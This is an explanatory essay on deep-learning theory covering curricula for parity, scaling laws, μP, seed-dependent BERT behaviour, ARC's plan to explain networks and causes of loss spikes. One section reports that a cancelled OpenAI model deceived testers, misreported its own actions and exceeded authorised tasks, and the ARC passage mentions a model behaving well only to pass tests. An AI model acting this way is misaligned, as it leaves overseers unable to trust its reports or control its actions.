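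Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, add intermediate results to the training data. For a parity, these are the running parities of the first relevant bit, the first two, the first three and so on. If the relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1, the running parities are 1, 1 and 0. Each depends only on the previous one and one new bit. For 10 relevant positions out of 100, this replaces one search among 1.7 × 10¹³ sets with ten searches among at most 100 bits each. Once the network can produce the intermediate results, the researchers remove them from the training data one at a time, until the network has to give the answer directly.

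They prove that this works for a simplified transformer with one layer. The number of examples in each phase grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits, however many of them are relevant, and the final network is correct on every possible input. The task is easier than it would be for an ordinary transformer, because a fixed component of the network already determines whether a number is odd or even, so training only has to find which bits to add up.

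An experiment without this component trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on 25-bit inputs with 12 relevant positions and wrong labels in 10% of the examples. Direct training failed, but gradually removing the hints succeeded, as did training on a mixture of examples with different numbers of hints in no particular order. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar contrast when fine-tuning on parities, with about 200 examples for a curriculum and about a million without one.

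These hints reveal a lot. The first running parity is the first relevant bit, so only someone who already knew the positions of the relevant bits could write the running parities. Changing how often each bit is +1 doesn't require knowing the positions, but it does require a way to get labels for the new inputs. Good hints are easier to find in other areas, for example in textbooks that show the working. If real training data often contain intermediate steps, that may partly explain why gradient descent succeeds on them.

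A reward for the right final answer is a poor substitute for such steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a task, a long chain of parities, on which supervised fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning fails. A model that guesses at each step almost never gets the whole chain right, so it gets hardly any rewards to learn from.

The shortcut a network learns can also be less reliable than the step-by-step method. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to add as many as 25 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. None learned this from final answers alone. Many learned it when the intermediate sums were gradually removed during training, but on inputs from a different distribution, these networks were more likely to fail than those that still wrote out each sum.

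### Deep learning as a search for programs

If gradient descent can't find every pattern a network can represent, the patterns it does find must differ from the rest in some way. Furman proposes that deep learning is "a tractable form of program synthesis", a search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution that combines small pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. He thinks many researchers at the leading AI companies hold some version of this idea, and doesn't claim to have originated it.

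The ideal behind the hypothesis is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme from the 1960s. It assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data and halves that weight for each additional bit of length, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. No computer can run it exactly, and even the approximations take exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent finds similar programs in a completely different way.

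His most direct evidence comes from inside trained networks. One small transformer learned modular addition by turning the numbers into angles on a circle. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, researchers found units that detect cars by combining the outputs of wheel, window and car-body detectors. The network uses the same simple edge detectors for many kinds of object.

He also argues from general facts about networks. The number of parameters needed to approximate an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a photograph can have a million inputs. Since networks of practical size can classify photographs, the functions they learn must have special structure. The known examples where deep networks need exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones are mostly functions computable step by step. A network that does well on new images after training on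 real labels can also memorise random labels, so how well it generalises depends on whether the data have a simple explanation. Networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, as they might if they were converging on the same few programs.

The evidence from inside networks consists of selected cases, and Furman acknowledges that results this clean are very rare. In his view, other networks look messy because researchers lack the right tools, just as measuring individual transistors wouldn't reveal the program a chip is running. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute by looking inside more networks, because clear structure would support it and a lack of clear structure wouldn't count against it. The general facts also have other possible explanations. For example, the volume hypothesis explains good performance on unseen data without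 assuming that networks learn programs.

Parity is a better test of the hypothesis, because it separates simplicity from ease of search. It takes about 44 bits to specify which 10 of 100 positions matter, so a parity is a very short program. Solomonoff induction would strongly favour it, but gradient descent can't find it in any reasonable time. In the discussion below his essay, Furman agrees that parities are easy for an ideal learner and hard for SGD. The hypothesis therefore has to be about programs that are both simple and reachable by small improvements.

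He calls it a mystery why a method that uses only local information finds good solutions efficiently, and he has no precise definition of a program for a network whose weights can vary continuously. He tentatively suggests that programs with shared parts may lie close together, with simple programs on the way to more complex ones, so training could build a solution piece by piece.

Experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues partly support the idea that composite tasks are easier. Without the intermediate sums, transformers learned remainders less often when the divisor was prime. Divisors of 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16. A network can compute the remainder for 15 from the remainders for 3 and 5, which takes fewer units, and the researchers conjecture that this makes it easier to learn. But 16 has no such decomposition, and their construction needs at least as much width for 16 as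 for 13, so the conjecture doesn't explain why 16 was easier than 13.

A reader with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected to Furman's terminology. In that field, program synthesis means practical techniques for generating programs from specifications or examples, often by searching a restricted set of programs. Every function a computer can calculate is a program, so the reader thought Furman was saying only that fitting programs is a form of curve fitting. Furman replied that he meant the reverse, that what looks like generic curve fitting behaves like a search over programs. He had chosen "synthesis" over "induction" partly because gradient descent seems to construct programs instead of enumerating them. The reader answered that enumeration is a standard synthesis technique and the first that students learn.

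After rereading the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", the reader found the claim clear but almost obvious, and asked what else networks could be doing. This second objection is more serious, because a hypothesis about how networks learn should rule something out. Furman answered that many researchers still regard networks as black boxes that merely approximate functions, which shows that people disagree with him but doesn't provide an experiment that could prove him wrong.

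Other work supports parts of the idea and questions the rest. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that preferring networks with small weights is already a strong preference for short programs. If training reaches the smallest weights that fit the data, this would help explain why it finds simple solutions, but not how it reaches those weights. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that a network could learn to search over programs, but argues that training it to predict the next token doesn't imply that it will. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that finding a preference for simplicity in networks "can only be a starting point" for explaining why they do well on new data.

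### The generality that remains

Gradient descent is general in the practical sense that the same method, with small changes, has worked on many unrelated tasks. It doesn't find some short rules that a network could represent, such as parity, and it can imitate any efficient learning algorithm only in specially constructed networks. In the tasks where it succeeds, a partial solution probably already lowers the loss. For example, a language model that has learned only which words are common predicts text better than one that guesses at random, and it improves again when it learns which words tend to follow each other.

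This account is still informal. Shamir concluded that a theory of why training succeeds would need assumptions about the inputs and the target together. For text, making those assumptions raises the earlier problem of defining a typical case. A developer with a new task therefore can't yet calculate whether it offers enough partial progress for gradient descent to follow.

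## How far the results of training can be explained

Developers with an unfamiliar task have to train a network to find out how well it performs, but those scaling up an existing language model can often predict its loss to within a few per cent before training starts. According to the third premise of the local-search view, little more than this can be explained. Whether that is true depends on what needs explaining: the final loss, the score on a particular task, the algorithm the network has learned, or its behaviour in a situation unlike its training data.

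Suppose two networks have learned to add numbers below 100, one by storing a table of all the answers and the other by learning to carry digits. Both have a loss close to zero and score 100% on new tests with numbers below 100, but the difference between their algorithms shows when they are asked for 123 + 456. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two real networks can likewise do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently.

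### Predicting the loss

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, using constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

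N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A loss of E would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited model and limited text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

The researchers worked at DeepMind, which had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. A similar amount of computation could train a model with a quarter of the parameters on nearly five times as much text. The formula gives these predictions:

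| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The smaller model's size raises its predicted loss by 0.03, but the extra text lowers it by almost 0.09. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the predicted improvement raises the typical value of p from about 13.6% to 14.4%. DeepMind trained the smaller model, and it did outperform Gopher, although it was more than four times as large as any model in the fit.

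The constants are less certain than this success suggests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. These values predict losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Each is within 2% of the original prediction, but the gap between the models is only half as large as first predicted. The new fit also raises E, the estimated loss that no model could avoid, from 1.69 to 1.82, so treating E as a measured property of human language would be unwise.

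Researchers can use a formula like this to predict the loss, but it doesn't explain why the loss takes that value. With the original constants, halving the size penalty takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, and nobody can yet derive that number from a description of the text and the architecture. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the exponents, such as the number of dimensions along which the data vary, or the task's mix of a few common skills and many rare ones. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

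### Loss curves that share one shape

The regularity extends to the whole training run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained families of models of different sizes, each for the length of time that made the best use of its computation. They subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable loss from each loss curve, then rescaled the curves so that every run ended with a loss of 1 after 1 unit of computation. The resulting curves were almost identical.

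The scaling law suggests why. The computation for a run is proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can have 1% more parameters in exchange for about 1% less text. This lowers the size penalty by a per cent and raises the data penalty by b per cent. At the best split the two effects cancel, so the data penalty is always a/b times the size penalty. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a/b is 0.95 for models of any size. If a run that has seen a fraction x of its text behaves like a complete run on that much text, its excess loss, relative to the excess at the end, is

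(1 + 0.95x^(−0.37))/1.95.

A quarter of the way through training, the excess is 32% above its final value, and halfway through it is 14% above. Neither figure depends on the size of the model.

Treating half of a long run as a complete short run is reasonable only if the learning rate stays constant. When Qiu, Xiao and colleagues lowered the rate during training, the rescaled curves of different models matched even more closely, differing by less than the random variation between seeds. They explain this with a simple model of minibatch noise. The match disappeared when they scaled the hyperparameters badly, so developers can also use it to check whether they have scaled them well. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models they trained with practical recipes, and they used departures from the common curve as an early sign that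 a run had gone wrong.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Scaling laws and collapsing curves both require well-chosen hyperparameters, but trying many learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute. Trying them on a small model helps only if the best learning rate stays the same as the model grows, and with the usual set-up it changes.

If a hidden unit has n inputs of size about 1 and random initial weights of about 1/√n, the weighted sum it computes starts with a size of about 1, because many of the terms cancel. Adam then moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. Each weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss, given its input, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and a single step can change the sum by about nη. With a learning rate of 0.001, that change is 0.1 in a layer of width 100 and 10 in a layer of width 10,000,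 where it is about ten times the sum's original size. The wider layer therefore needs a learning rate about 100 times smaller to keep the change the same.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which builds this correction into the network. For Adam, it sets the learning rate of the hidden layers to η₀/n, so that one step changes the sum by about η₀ at any width, and a value of η₀ that works for a narrow network should also work for a wide one. μP also changes how the output layer is scaled. The very wide networks in the section on guarantees scaled each of their m hidden units by 1/√m, so their features barely changed. μP scales each unit by 1/m, so every unit has to shift by about 1 to change the output by 1, and the features keep changing during training at any width. Simon and colleagues explain that any scaling that lets the network learn without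 diverging leads to either frozen features or changing ones.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the method in *Tensor Programs V*. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate for a transformer fell as they made the network wider, but with μP it stayed nearly constant. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model.

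μP describes how a good learning rate changes with width, so developers still have to find its value by trial on the small model. The mathematics also concerns networks of unlimited width. It doesn't establish how quickly the best settings approach their limit as width increases, and Simon and colleagues point out that real networks are narrow compared with the amount of data they train on. Later work has found a small set of statistics that settle down quickly with width and largely determine the best settings, which may explain why the method works so well in practice.

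A similar rule applies to the batch size. In SGD, doubling the batch size and the learning rate while taking half as many steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. If the gradient hardly varies over two small steps, one step of twice the length, along the average of the two gradients, ends in nearly the same place. For adaptive methods such as Adam, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

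### A theory that is coarse on purpose

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that a "learning mechanics" is emerging: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws and the edge of stability, rules for hyperparameters such as μP, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

For some solvable networks, it is possible to calculate which solution training will reach, even when infinitely many solutions have the same loss. Take a network with two weights in a row and the loss (vw − 1)², which is zero anywhere on the curve vw = 1. The slope is 2(vw − 1)w for v and 2(vw − 1)v for w, so with very small steps, v² and w² change at the same rate and the difference between them stays fixed. If training starts at v = 2 and w = 0.1, the difference is 3.99. The only point on the curve with positive weights and that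 difference is v ≈ 2.06, w ≈ 0.49, so training must end there.

Larger networks also have conserved quantities of this kind. They arise when the weights can be changed without changing the function the network computes, for example by doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out. Ordinary SGD breaks these conservation laws slightly, in a predictable way. But the laws give only about one constraint for each hidden unit, which is far too few to determine what a large network learns.

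Another solvable case shows the order in which a network learns. Suppose it has to learn two independent patterns, of strengths 3 and 1, and represents each by the product p of a separate pair of equal weights. If the loss for a pattern of strength s is ½(s − p)², then p grows at the rate 2p(s − p). When both products start at 0.001, the strong pattern is half learned at time 1.3 and the weak one at time 3.5. Each product grows slowly at first because p is small, then rises quickly, so the loss falls in steps. Larger networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody has a general definition of "simple" that would let us predict the order.

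Infinite width is part of a broader idea that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They suggest that a real network may approximate an infinitely large one, with extra width and depth reducing the error. Similarly, a weather model's results get closer to those of the continuous equations when it divides the atmosphere into smaller boxes. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks a general benefit that they couldn't get any other way.

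One piece of evidence for recurring patterns is that some image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and image models also represent things more similarly as they improve, though the apparent similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to the search for a theory of deep learning. One objection is that researchers have looked for decades without finding a theory. They reply that large, successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades. Another objection is that language models may be too complicated for a theory built up from first principles. They agree that this will take a long time, but point out that partial theories such as μP are already useful. To those who think a theory of the data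 is needed more than a theory of the networks, they reply that both are necessary. They also doubt that AI systems will soon make human theorists superfluous, and argue that people who have to oversee such systems will need a theory they can read.

These are good reasons to continue, and the partial theories are real achievements, but the replies don't show how much the theory will eventually explain. Simon and colleagues expect progress within the next decade on problems such as calculating scaling-law exponents in advance. They concede much of another objection, that what matters is how a model behaves. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They say learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from behaviour.

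### From the loss to a score

The loss of a language model is an average over every token in a large amount of text, whereas most tests measure a small part of what the model can do. On a widely used set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60.0%. The scaling law predicted which model would have the lower loss, but it does not predict exam scores.

Scores can also change much faster than the loss. Suppose an answer requires ten steps, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right about 11% of the time. If the success rate for each step rises to 95%, that figure rises to 60%. To forecast a score, a developer would have to know how the success rate for each step depends on the loss, which can differ between tasks and training methods. Nvidia's Muon model, for example, had a lower loss than its AdamW counterpart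 but did worse at mathematics.

### A hundred runs with nearly the same score

Knowing a model's score still leaves much of its behaviour unknown, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs used the same pretrained weights and the same examples, and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added output layer.

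On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences designed to reveal how the networks reached their answers. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs.

A network can do well on the ordinary test by checking whether the second sentence reuses the words of the first, because few training examples penalise this shortcut. A run that scores 0% on the swapped sentences behaves as if it relied entirely on the shortcut, while one that scores 66% must be using word order to some extent. McCoy and colleagues think the loss probably has many local minima that a network with so few built-in biases is about equally likely to reach. They didn't measure the loss between the runs, so this explanation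 is plausible but not established.

The BERT experiment shows that the architecture, the data, the training method and the test score together may not determine how a network behaves on unfamiliar input. A theory that predicted all 100 test scores perfectly would still not have distinguished a run that never recognises a swap from one that usually does. BERT is small and old, and current models handle much harder sentences, so the experiment is not evidence about what networks can understand today.

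### Finding the behaviour afterwards

Developers of the largest current models also discover some behaviour only by testing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without asking.

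According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the cancelled model wrote better than its predecessor, gave up less easily and could handle complex jobs on its own. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard. This is a partial explanation, but it doesn't predict how often training will produce a model that oversteps. OpenAI was still investigating the cause and hoped to build later models on the same base model.

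These press reports contain no figures and don't rule out that someone at OpenAI had foreseen the problem. But the company had scheduled a launch, so it presumably expected the model to pass its tests. Although OpenAI could record every weight and training step, it still had to run the model to find out how it behaved.

### The bet that explanations are affordable

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to close this gap by calculating a network's behaviour from its weights. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he has gone back to lead it. He observes that if simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, people can eventually work out why, and their analysis then agrees with the simulation. In contrast, he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but he can't derive that rate from how the model works.

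ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation of the billiard-ball kind, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He supports the second assumption with the history of mathematics, in which people found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and could reliably explain them by hand too. If gradient descent finds the patterns in a network, perhaps it can also find the explanations. The analogy has a weakness, because mathematicians tend to notice patterns that are simple enough for a person to state, and training doesn't select a network's behaviour for that kind of simplicity.

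ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a more specific argument that explicitly treats training as a search. The argument assumes that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a way to score one. If an explanation takes no more bits to write down than the network, guessing the explanation at random takes no longer than guessing the network at random.

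Training changes a network step by step rather than by random guessing, so ARC repeats the argument for a local search. Suppose each step finds a useful change to the network by guessing 20 bits, which takes about a million tries. A thousand steps then build a network of 20,000 bits in about a billion tries. Suppose also that we have a good explanation of the network before a given step. If 20 bits are also enough to update the explanation after the step, then finding the update takes no longer than finding the step did. Keeping the explanation up to date throughout the search then takes about as much computation as the search itself. But if some step needed 60 new bits of explanation at once, finding them would take about 10¹⁸ tries. ARC thinks an argument that works for this kind of local search would probably extend to gradient descent.

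ARC itself gives an example in which the explanation is longer than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities in the grid come from moving patterns called gliders, and explaining such a regularity may require describing 250 particular cells. Searching for those cells while learning the rules would therefore be too slow. But a glider matters only if it appears often when the grid starts in a random state, so a search that takes about as long as running the grid should find it too. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation of a network takes no more computation than finding and running the network.

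The step-by-step argument also requires a partial explanation to score better than none, because otherwise a local search couldn't build up a complete one. Parity shows that a problem can have a short solution even when partial solutions score no better than none. ARC can reply that its search has help, because it uses information from a network that training has already improved step by step. It is an open question whether this help is enough.

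### Competing with random samples

One way to judge an explanation is by whether it reduces the computation needed for prediction. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on a sample of inputs. If the output is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest, 10,000 runs give the average to within about 0.005. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that makes sampling unnecessary. With that explanation, one could deduce an equally accurate estimate from the network's structure in the same time as sampling takes.

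Suppose a function of 100 bits outputs 1 for 49% of its inputs, while a rough analysis suggests 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, but a deductive method has to find the reason for it. For example, if it finds that only the first ten bits affect the output, it can run the function on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. Without an explanation, it isn't allowed to generalise. If it tried a hundred inputs that all gave 1, it would count only those hundred and assume nothing about the rest.

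In its simplest form, the principle can be satisfied trivially by an "explanation" that just contains the average. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

An explanation would help most with rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster in a random sample would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three causes could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

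An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, "train and explain". It requires every training method to have a companion method that is given the same random choices and produces the explanation in about the same time. If this version is true, training and explaining a network would take about twice as much computation as training it alone.

The explanation could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand. In the discussion of his post, Christiano gives the example of a chess program. The explanation would help to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It would never contain the sentence "the program isn't trying to win", but the predicted chance of winning would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying to win.

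ARC's results so far concern much simpler objects. In 2025 it reported a method that matches sampling for some problems with random ingredients. It said it believed it also had one for random networks with several layers, but hadn't finished the proof. It had made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Christiano writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Its test cases include a set of tiny models called AlgZoo, and explaining them would be "a huge milestone". A reader replied, claiming to have derived the exact accuracy of several AlgZoo models, including one with 432 parameters, from their weights. Outsiders can't check this because the reader keeps the code private.

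### Which facts need an explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of the plan. One of his objections, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, is that there is no clear line between regularities that can be accepted without explanation and those that can't. A model has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in text, and there is nothing further in the model to explain. In its training data, the model also behaves well whenever someone asks it to, but accepting this regularity without explanation would defeat the purpose, because a model that behaved well only to pass its tests would show the same regularity.

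In a 2026 reply, Christiano says that ARC's view has changed, and that it now aims to explain everything about a computation that doesn't depend on outside data. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. ARC allows only facts about the outside world to go unexplained, and prefers these to be simple. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

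This answer makes the plan clearer and more demanding, as Christiano acknowledges. A practical problem remains because language models learn from text that nobody can describe with a formula. ARC would have to learn the relevant facts about the text separately, and it has postponed most of that work until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

### Before a run and after it

Present explanations of the results of training are coarse. This may be due to gradient descent itself or to the limits of what researchers currently know, and the answer differs between forecasting a training run and explaining a finished network.

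The results of training depend on the random seed, which limits how well they can be forecast. In the experiment of McCoy and colleagues, some runs ignored word order and others used it, though they differed only in their seed. A forecast that leaves out the seed can at best give the share of runs that will behave in each way. A forecast that includes it may have to follow the early phase of training, when Kwok and colleagues found that extremely small changes can send a run to a different minimum. There is no known way to make such a forecast faster than carrying out the run.

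The limit doesn't apply everywhere, since the image generators produce the same pictures. It seems to matter most when several rules fit the training data about equally well. The BERT runs would presumably have behaved more alike if they had been trained on more sentences in which a swap changes the answer. Developers can therefore make behaviour more predictable by choosing the training data, if they know which situations to include.

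A trained network no longer depends on chance in this way, because its weights are fixed and can be inspected. Researchers have already worked out how a small network does modular addition, so at least some results of gradient descent can be explained. For large networks, the obstacle at present is a lack of methods. ARC had neither a strong argument that explanations are always feasible nor a convincing counterexample.

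A network that stores a secret encryption key, like the one in the previous section, would be very hard to explain. But training can't feasibly find its weights, so that example doesn't settle whether the networks that training does find can be explained. The word "only" in the third premise is therefore too strong for finished networks, though it describes what researchers can do with large ones today. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

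## How training runs fail

Developers can't yet explain most of what a large network has learned, but they can often find out why a training run went wrong. They regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's running averages. After a failure, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, change one thing and train again. These replays and experiments on small networks show that runs fail for different reasons. The loss can shoot up, or a fault in the code can make the model worse without obvious signs. A run can also stall because of its architecture, as with the 56-layer plain network, or because of its task, as with parity. Some runs that look like failures only need more time.

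### Attention logits that grow too large

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. It may pass within a few steps or ruin the model. If the loss rises and never recovers, the run has diverged.

One cause lies in the attention layers. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The inner product of one position's query with another's key, divided by a constant, is called an attention logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into weights for the positions, and these weights add up to 1.

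Suppose the logits for three positions are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the logits grow to 20, 10 and 0, the first position gets 99.995% and the others have almost no effect on the layer's output. The weights also become hard to correct, because the slope of the first weight with respect to its own logit falls from 0.22 to 0.00005.

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspect that logits can grow so large because they depend on two sets of weights. If the weights behind the queries and the keys both double, the logits quadruple. To measure the damage, they forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to various sizes. The loss got worse when the logits reached around 1,000. At 10,000, it was higher than the loss of a model with no attention or hidden layers, which can use only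 the current token to predict the next.

Dehghani and colleagues had encountered this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters. They solved it by normalising the queries and keys before taking their inner product, a step called qk-layernorm.

### Reproducing large failures in small models

Few groups can afford to repeat a very large run to study why it failed, but Wortsman and colleagues found that they could produce the same failures in small models by raising the learning rate. Without qk-layernorm, the learning rate at which training breaks down falls as models grow, so a small model at a high rate behaves like a large one at a normal rate. Qk-layernorm also works in larger models. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, which is very high for a transformer.

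Wortsman et al. (2023) predicted that a large model would fail to train by measuring smaller ones. They recorded the largest attention logit early in training for models of several sizes, and every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. A curve fitted to these measurements implied that the value would exceed 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

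The same approach revealed a problem that developers can miss because it causes no spike in the loss. Adam adds a small constant, ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the gradient size that it divides by, to prevent division by zero. As models get larger, their gradients shrink towards this value. When the typical gradient equals ε, the step is half its intended length, and when the gradient is a tenth of ε, the step is about an eleventh of that length. Parts of the network then learn very slowly. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate.

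These experiments concern runs that diverge slowly, and sudden spikes may have other causes. A failure that occurs only at large scale also won't appear in a small model at any learning rate.

### Adam's outdated averages

Adam can cause sudden spikes in the loss even when the loss has a very simple shape. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show this in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* using the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent with a small learning rate reduces this loss smoothly to zero, but under Adam the loss falls steadily for a while and then jumps.

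Adam's effective learning rate is η/√v, where v is a running average of the squared gradients and √v measures the typical gradient size. As θ approaches zero, the gradients and v shrink, so the effective learning rate rises. With the usual amount of momentum, the steps become unstable when the effective learning rate passes 38. For plain gradient descent, the 2/η threshold puts the limit at 2. If η is 0.001, Adam becomes unstable once √v falls below about 0.000026.

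From then on θ swings from side to side, further each time. The growing gradients should raise v and so shorten the steps, but v changes slowly because, with the default settings, the newest squared gradient gets a weight of only 0.1%. v still consists mostly of older, larger gradients, so it keeps falling and the steps keep getting longer even as the new gradients grow. By the time v has risen enough to shorten the steps, the loss has already jumped.

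A shorter memory makes this less likely. Suppose the gradient has been 1 for a long time and suddenly becomes 10. With the default settings, √v rises by only 5%, so without momentum the next step would be nearly ten times as long as usual. If the newest squared gradient had a weight of 10%, √v would more than triple and the step would be only three times as long as usual. Bai and colleagues found that shortening the memory reduces spikes, and that their explanation also fits spikes in transformers.

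*COPUS* (2026), which presents a method for changing the batch size during language-model training, describes a loss spike with a clear trigger. The learning rate rises with the batch size, but for a few steps v still reflects the gradients of the old batches. Until v adjusts, the steps are too long, and the loss spikes briefly.

### Bad data or a bad moment

Most spikes in large runs have no such obvious trigger, and researchers usually suspect the data first. Google's researchers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. According to *COPUS*, they dealt with each spike by going back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping the data that seemed to have triggered it.

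Skipping the text prevented the spikes. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), which describes the run, also reports that training on the same batches from a different checkpoint caused no spike. The text alone therefore didn't seem to cause the spikes, which seemed to occur only when a particular batch arrived while the network was in a particular state.

More recent experiments had similar results. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026) found that in small models, skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next one. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed visible spikes, but the models learned less well.

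The K2 Team (2026) provides the most detailed record in *K2-Horizon*. The team trained six open language models at the Institute of Foundation Models and published their training logs. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models received the same batches at every step, and so did the 3.7-billion model and a 36-billion mixture of experts. The spike counts in the table include spikes from stretches of training that the team later discarded. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

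| Model | Trained on the same batches as | Spikes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 billion | 509 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 7 billion | 105 | 13 |
| 3.7 billion | 36 billion | 226 | 1 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 3.7 billion | 33 | 5 |

If the batches alone caused the spikes, the two runs in each pair should have had similar numbers of them. The team defined a spike relative to each run's normal fluctuations, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but differences of five to seven times are hard to explain by the data alone. The comparison also shows that larger models don't always have more spikes.

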